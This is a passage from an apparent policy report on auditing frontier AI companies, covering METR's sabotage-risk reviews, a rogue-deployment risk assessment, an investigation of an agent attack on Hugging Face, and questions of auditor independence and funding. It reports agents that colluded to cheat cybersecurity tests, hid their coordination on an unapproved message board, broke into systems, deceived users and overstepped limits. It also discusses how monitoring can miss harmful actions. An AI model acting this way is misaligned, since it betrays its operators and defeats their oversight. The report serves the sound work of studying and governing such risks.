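| Hugging Face investigation | Six days on site in July and August 2026 | Records of the agents' activity, with the scope limited to the week of the attack |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff |

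### Reviewing the company's own argument

METR reviews the company's own case instead of building a separate one. Anthropic's first report making such a case argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that the same conclusion would hold for future models within a stated range (METR, 2025). METR agreed with the assessment of the risk.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote its own critique of the report, and METR (2025) lists an unredacted draft among its evidence. This kind of document is particularly useful because insiders know which arguments their colleagues find weak, so an auditor should always ask for it. According to METR, Anthropic shared another draft critique for the later review of Claude Opus 4.6 and answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

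METR's May 2026 review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR objected that surveys like the one Anthropic had used rarely produce well-calibrated answers. It also pointed out that the argument overlooked the chance that AI would speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. Within six months, METR found that this speedup was happening at Anthropic. METR had identified the gap in the argument without new measurements, but it took 11 weeks of working with the company's internal data to find out how much it mattered.

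### Assessing four companies at once

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR built its own case. It assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

METR measured agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. Agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert weeks, where progress was easy to check, but were much worse at strategy and stealth. To assess motive, METR collected real incidents and gave little weight to staged demonstrations. It documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents often deceived people or overstepped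 their limits to finish a hard task, but METR knew of none outside artificial scenarios that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could fail.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it very robust. The Hugging Face attack that summer was consistent with the conclusion that agents could plausibly have started one.

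The participating companies could not veto the public report, but they approved which non-public facts went into it. METR disclosed that a company could also have withdrawn without the public knowing, even after seeing an alarming private report. METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. That may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part, but it means a customer can't use the report to choose between them.

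### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, worked with Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The agents shared discoveries on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. The agents attacked Hugging Face as part of their research into how to exploit the scoring.

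OpenAI restricted METR's investigation to one week, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole period, but in less depth than METR's 91-page report. METR's account therefore gives much less detail about how the agents got that far than about the attack.

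The three investigators also had far too much material to read in the time available, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one. Wijk said the main problem was that the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. Greenblatt wrote that the output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

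An investigator in the same position could repeat part of the analysis with another developer's model and check a random sample of both sets of findings by hand, though this would take longer than six days.

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR had described what a full investigation should establish: which models took part, what safeguards were running, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and which features of training or deployment led to the behaviour. Investigators need to run the models and analyse the training data to find the causes. The team at OpenAI couldn't query the main model, so it was better placed to describe what the agents did than to explain why they did it.

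### Measuring research acceleration at Anthropic

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate.

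Results on tasks that are easy to check may overstate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks and wasn't confident. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

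Still, the study gave outsiders new information. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### What the audit report should contain

A report should present its findings one at a time, because an auditor may be sure of one and doubtful about another, as METR was about computing power and bottlenecks. For each, it should give the scope, the auditor's confidence and the reasons for it, the questions that remain open, and the conditions under which the finding lapses. For Apollo's claim about internal use, an invented finding might read:

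> The auditors searched the records of every internal session with models A and B from January to March and found no attempt at subversion. They are moderately confident that there were no repeated attempts, because their search found 80% of the fake attempts they had planted. They cannot rule out an isolated attempt. They had no records for model C, which staff began using in February. This finding expires on 30 June, or earlier if the company gives either model new permissions or changes how it records their reasoning.

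A reader can act on this. The board could ask why the records for model C were missing, and a regulator could ask to see the fake attempts. "We found no evidence of subversion" would also be true, but it would hide both problems.

Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detection. This lets Apollo publish the first without waiting for the second, but someone who reads only the report on training might mistake it for a verdict on all four claims.

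The board, the regulator and the public need different amounts of detail. The board should get everything, including any weaknesses the company hasn't fixed, who is responsible for fixing each one, and by when. A regulator needs enough of the evidence and method to repeat part of the work. Under the Illinois law the state receives only the redacted copy, so a company that wants to share more would have to do so separately. The public version can leave out anything that would help an attacker, but it should explain how the omissions affect the conclusions.

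The conclusions and confidence levels should be identically worded in all three versions. One audience is misled if the board reads "moderate confidence" and the public reads "no evidence of a problem".

### When a finding goes out of date

METR's May 2026 review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which already existed when the review was published and had completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in April. This did not make METR wrong about Opus 4.6, but a reader who took the review as a judgement on all of Anthropic's models would have been mistaken, because an argument that one model is unlikely to automate research doesn't carry over to a stronger one.

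New tools can also invalidate an audit finding, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose an auditor finds that a coding agent can't damage the training of its successor because it has no access to the training code. That finding no longer holds once an engineer grants the agent access.

The contract should therefore require the company to tell the auditor when:

- staff start using a more capable model, whether or not the company plans to release it
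- a model gets new tools or permissions, such as internet access
- the company changes how it trains a model to reason, or how it records the reasoning
- someone removes or weakens a safeguard that a finding relied on
- an incident contradicts a finding, or someone discovers that a test was faulty

Not every trigger requires a full audit. According to METR, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it updated answers to key claims from the *Frontier Risk Report* questionnaire. An auditor can use updated answers to find out with little effort which conclusions to re-examine, but should verify at least the answers that changed.

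Findings should also have an end date, because a company may not notice a trigger or may prefer not to report it. A few months seems about right at present. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026, and thinks periodic checks of a company are more promising for misalignment risks than checks tied to each release.

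### Did any of these audits change a decision?

Some checks led to better wording in documents, which is useful but doesn't by itself make a model safer. METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the later one (METR, 2026). In May it wrote a second review to take account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the section on automated research (METR, 2026). These expectations don't confirm that Anthropic made the changes, and METR (2026) also recommended the original review, which assessed the text as METR had received it.

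After METR and Redwood's three-week pilot in the summer, OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw they found that affected its live safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system* (2026) reported that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes. Confirming them would take relatively little effort. If OpenAI did make the fixes, they are the clearest practical benefit from any of METR's work inside these companies.

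It's harder to credit the Hugging Face investigation with changing anything. OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring, but it described these steps as responses to the incident rather than the investigation. It published its own plan for improvements when METR's report came out, so it must have decided on much of the plan beforehand. The investigators' questions may have influenced the plan, but there is no public evidence that they did.

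The acceleration study could have the largest effect. Cotra said that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei called for slower progress in September, while METR was still at work, so METR's published findings can't have prompted his call.

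There is no public evidence that any of these four pieces of work stopped or delayed a model's release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model. A company might have changed its plans privately, and a company has no reason to change anything when reviewers agree with it. But the companies also hadn't publicly committed to act on METR's findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

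A board can deal with part of this before the audit starts by asking managers to write down what they will do if each claim fails. OpenAI could commit, for example, that if Apollo finds that a model attempted subversion during internal use, the company will suspend that model's access to training code until Apollo has checked the repair. It would then be easy to see whether the audit had made a difference.

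## Keeping auditors independent, qualified and paid

Most outside evaluators work at a frontier AI company by invitation, and the company can choose not to invite them again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Companies can also influence auditors by paying them, hiring their staff or getting on well with them in the office. Accounting has remedies for most of these problems, but several of those remedies require more auditors than the AI field has.

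### Choosing the auditor and controlling the next invitation

A company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. Standard contract terms would reduce the benefit of doing so by giving every auditor the same access and the same right to publish. But the company could still pick the auditor whose past reports were most favorable, unless someone else makes the choice.

Both the Illinois law and the evaluators' AEF-1 standard forbid payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues think this is not enough, because auditors may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. Nonprofits that charge nothing have the same problem, since they can't test unreleased models without the company's permission. A multi-year contract that the company can't end because of a finding would help.

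Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. If a company says that no model ever attempted subversion during internal use but won't hand over the records, the auditor would count the refusal against the claim.

### How auditors are paid now

AI evaluators generally get their money from a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. METR relies on donors. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC reported. Donors may spread their commitments over several years, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but METR clearly has much more money than it did.

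METR lists the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. CNBC reported that METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

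METR does accept free credits for using the companies' models, and these can be worth a lot. Thieves who stole one of its access keys in March 2026 used about $600,000 of credits from one developer. If a developer withdrew its credits, METR would have to run fewer tests or pay a large bill, so free credits give companies some of the influence that fees would. An auditor can limit this influence by publishing the value of its credits and keeping enough money in reserve to replace them.

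Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said the importance and urgency of the work justified this, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

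Anthropic and Accenture also do other business together, including an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and a partnership, both announced by Anthropic, that brings its Claude models to Accenture's clients. The open letter on embedded evaluators, published the same day as the Faculty deal, called for evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier companies. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. It could probably survive losing Anthropic because it has enough other clients, which a small evaluator might not have. But a damning report on Claude could put off the clients Accenture is recommending it to.

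Some evaluators raise money from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. The money makes it less dependent on any one customer for a while, though its investors will presumably want it to win more customers later.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid relying heavily on a single client. Other fields typically cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that earned all its fees in equal parts from the six companies in the White House Accord would get about 17% from each. Either the limit for AI has to be higher or auditors need other clients, such as banks and hospitals that use AI.

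### Shares, jobs, families and beliefs

Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that make them, and some still own shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. Extending the ban to the whole team might leave too few experts, particularly because former employees of a private company can't always sell their shares quickly.

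They take a similar approach to recent employees. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, someone who has just left a company could work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical question. The lead auditor might then be in charge in name only, while the subcontractor does all the work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings should discourage this, and a similar rule has improved results in financial auditing.

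METR's critics object to less formal ties as well. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their closeness to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about catastrophes caused by AI.

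Curi gave two examples of personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an employee had just left Anthropic to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

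This reply deals with payment better than with personal ties. Disclosure rules should cover close relatives, including any posts they are discussing.

A more serious allegation, about METR's donors, has much weaker support. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, claimed that METR ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz has said he gets no personal benefit from the shares. METR's public list of supporters names neither him nor the two organisations in Bass's account, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete. METR's ban on donations covers AI companies' employees but doesn't mention their shareholders. Publishing every large donor's known stakes in AI companies would let readers judge conflicts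 of interest for themselves.

These criticisms point to opposite biases. Someone who profits from Anthropic's success has a reason to judge it leniently, while someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may be too quick to see danger. METR's published reviews don't fit either pattern neatly, since it agreed with Anthropic's first sabotage report but found a serious gap in a later argument about automated research. Disclosure does little to counter bias from shared beliefs, because everyone on a team may hold them sincerely. A second audit team with different views would do more, which is a good reason to follow the open letter's advice to bring in several organisations.

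### Embedded auditors and bank examiners

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects auditors who work on site to lose some of their impartiality, because they get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and then have to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", Krywko reported.

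Embedded evaluation at AI companies is too new for anyone to know how often this happens. Keeping auditors away from staff to prevent it would make the audit worse. Chiodo himself says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Apollo needs OpenAI's approval to talk to the company's employees, so the bigger danger there is probably that auditors hear too little from staff, rather than that they become friends with them.

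Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners fits the way both work. Both are always on site, so they can watch managers make decisions instead of reading about them months later. The comparison also fits Chiodo's worry, because examiners can become friends with bank staff too.

METR's team has less power than bank examiners, because it is at Anthropic by invitation, and it is also smaller. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind the process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models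 become more capable.

Krell is right about an audit of the whole company, but six people may be plenty for a narrow question, as METR's one-person pilot in March suggests.

Rotating the team's members would help against capture, but each new person needs time to learn how the company works, and METR can't replace a team of six very often. It would be easier to have someone who never works on site challenge the team's conclusions. At METR this would need an exception to the internal wall around the embedded team, which protects Anthropic's secrets but also shuts out the colleagues most likely to notice that the team has become too lenient. METR and Anthropic could let one or two senior people read the evidence for this purpose.

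### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has since proposed a federal clearinghouse. The table shows who would probably choose the auditor under each arrangement.

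| Who pays | Who selects the auditor | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | Please the client and win the next contract |
| All frontier companies, through a levy | An industry body or an independent one | Go easy on the whole industry, if the companies control the body |
| Government | A regulator or other agency | Avoid findings that embarrass the government or threaten the budget |
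| Insurers | The insurer | Measure insured losses carefully and neglect other harm |
| Philanthropists | Usually the auditor and the company, by agreement | Please donors and keep the company's permission |
| Companies that join the clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Stay on good terms with the clearinghouse; companies can stay out |

A levy wouldn't have to be large. A charge of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 from a company at the Illinois threshold, roughly the price of one AAL-1 audit, and $20 million from a company with revenue of $20 billion. Deciding who spends the money is harder, because if the companies control it jointly, they might still choose a friendly auditor.

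Insurers could pay for audits of smaller AI risks, since they lose money if they underestimate them. Some insurers are already trying to exclude AI from their policies, so this is more likely to work if governments settle what insurers may exclude and require AI suppliers to carry explicit cover. Brundage and colleagues think insurers are best suited to the everyday risks of using AI and less suited to the much more uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer's loss also stops at the policy limit. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion, so insurers are a poor choice to commission an audit of a claim about biological weapons.

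Philanthropy already works as a source of funding, as METR shows. But donors can lose interest, and their money doesn't give an auditor any right to enter a company.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job, so that companies would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because, according to the paper, recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence.

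A federal clearinghouse could come under the same influence, and it would decide who audits whom. A bigger weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so a company that fears a strict auditor can stay out. Congress could require companies to join before they can sell AI to the government, but that wouldn't reach those that don't sell to it. The clearinghouse would also need several qualified auditors to choose from, because neutral assignment makes no difference if only one organisation can check a claim about biological weapons.

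For dangerous capabilities, a compulsory levy with independent assignment seems the best of these options, because the company would control neither the auditor's pay nor the choice of auditor. It would need a law, as would a compulsory version of the clearinghouse. Until such a law exists, philanthropic funding is better than direct payment for any auditor that can get it. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, the biggest new one of the year, uses the payment model that Brundage and colleagues hoped the field would move away from.

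### Accreditation and an "auditor of auditors"

After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI auditors. It would write the standards, subject to government approval. It would also inspect auditors' work, and could withdraw their accreditation, fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. As a private organisation, it could pay more than the government does, which matters because the people it needs could work for an AI company instead.

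Two competent auditors could publish very different numbers for the same audit because, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, a result can depend heavily on how the auditor scores cheating. A second auditor's disagreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the first did a bad job. When the scoring method explains the difference, the oversight body should fix the standard and take no action against the auditors.

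The oversight board could itself fall under the influence of the people it oversees. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues would give many of its seats to people from outside both AI and auditing, and fund it from several sources. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members, so that no single government controls the board. Shared control would suit companies that sell their models worldwide, but it could take years to negotiate.

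Accreditation would apply to people as well as organisations. A basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or information security. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under someone who has it. Anyone commissioning an audit of a claim about biological weapons could ask for an accredited lead auditor and at least one team member with the biosecurity endorsement.

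California's planned registry and state credential are a start on this. At the federal level, the policy nonprofit Fathom has proposed government licences for "independent verification organisations" and helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which includes these licences. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could depend on the big AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

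The power to withdraw accreditation works only if other auditors can take over. METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier, so suspending it would leave Anthropic with no outside auditor at that level of access. An oversight body might hesitate to suspend METR even if METR deserved it. Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to report on the number and quality of audits at least quarterly. They suggest that AI companies help pay for this, but the watchdogs would then depend partly on money from the companies whose audits they review.

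### Legal protection for honest auditors

An auditor's fee is tiny compared with the damages a company could claim. Protos reports that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026. If a critical audit report cut that by 1%, the loss would be nearly $10 billion, more than 10,000 times the likely cost of an AAL-1 audit. Even a weak lawsuit could ruin a small auditor. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which are the ones the public most needs audited.

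Some tests also require auditors to break a company's rules. To find out whether a company notices an attacker who splits a harmful project across several accounts, auditors have to open several accounts and behave like attackers. The test is useless if the company knows who they are and treats them differently, but if it doesn't know, it may ban or sue them.

Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect auditors from lawsuits and account bans if they test in good faith, disclose their rules of engagement, report problems responsibly and don't misuse confidential material. If challenged, auditors would have to show that they met these conditions, so a careless or dishonest auditor could still be liable.

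The rule also has to keep somebody liable for harm. If a clean audit shielded the developer and the safe harbour shielded the auditor, victims would have nobody to sue. The simplest solution is to protect the auditor without reducing the developer's liability.

Companies can act before a law requires it. They can publish permission to test, provide a channel for reporting problems, and promise in the contract not to sue or ban auditors over good-faith work. An auditor should be wary of a company that refuses to make that promise.

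### Too few qualified people

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* CNBC reports that METR employs fewer than 50 people full-time. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff. The UK AI Security Institute is much bigger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

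If each of the six companies in the Accord admitted a team of six, as Anthropic has, they would need 36 people in total, or most of an organisation the size of METR. Having a small staff also makes an auditor dependent on the companies it audits, even if they pay it nothing. Unless Apollo has grown, its six-person team at OpenAI is about a third of its staff. If OpenAI ended the arrangement, Apollo would have to find other work for all six.

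Chiodo thinks an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because auditors can't examine work that none of them understands. This is practical if it means covering each kind of role without needing as many people as the company has. An audit of the biological-weapons claim would need a biosecurity specialist and people who have trained models, built safety filters and secured servers.

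Brundage and colleagues see universities as the quickest source of new auditors. Many graduate students and professors already have the technical skills and would benefit from the extra income and experience, but they would need training in how to run an audit. Some will also want jobs at AI companies later, so the same rules on conflicts of interest should apply to them.

### Auditors' own security

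Even an independent auditor will lose its access if it can't keep secrets. METR (2026) traced the March theft to a researcher's personal server, which ran an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an AI agent on the server for its access key and used the key over three weeks.

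METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of computing and produce many error messages. The credits were also free, so there was no bill to check and no spending limit on the key. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, which limited the damage.

The May incident could have been worse because METR had accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models but also contained some sensitive material. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it too.

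METR already had a recognised security certificate, SOC 2 Type I, before the March theft. A company choosing an auditor should therefore check certificates but also ask about past incidents and what changed afterwards. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems, tightened its rules on personal servers and added spending alerts. Before publishing its account of the incidents, it showed the account to some of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes, which it disclosed.

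Secrets can also leak in conversation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff that calendar event names may appear on meeting-room displays, and that saying "we don't have access to that model" can reveal which models METR can access. New employees practise answering awkward questions. Auditors who move between rival companies need this training at least as much as they need encryption.

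### Questions for judging an auditor's independence

Few of today's auditors would do well on all of these questions. A weak answer is a reason to add a safeguard or a second auditor, and a refusal to answer is a reason to choose a different auditor.

- Who chose this auditor, and which other auditors did they consider?
- How much of the auditor's income comes from the company, its investors or its business partners? What are its free credits worth, and could it replace them?
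- Does the auditor, or its parent company, sell anything else to the company or with it?
- Who on the team has worked for the company in the past few years, owns its shares, is discussing a job there or has a close relative there?
- Can the company end the contract, or refuse the next one, because it dislikes a finding? Has the auditor criticised a company before and kept its access?
- How long have the people on site been there, and who outside the team has seen the evidence and challenged their conclusions?
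- Has the company promised not to sue the auditor or ban its accounts over good-faith work?
- Has anyone with the same access repeated one of the auditor's audits, and can anyone withdraw its accreditation if the work is bad?
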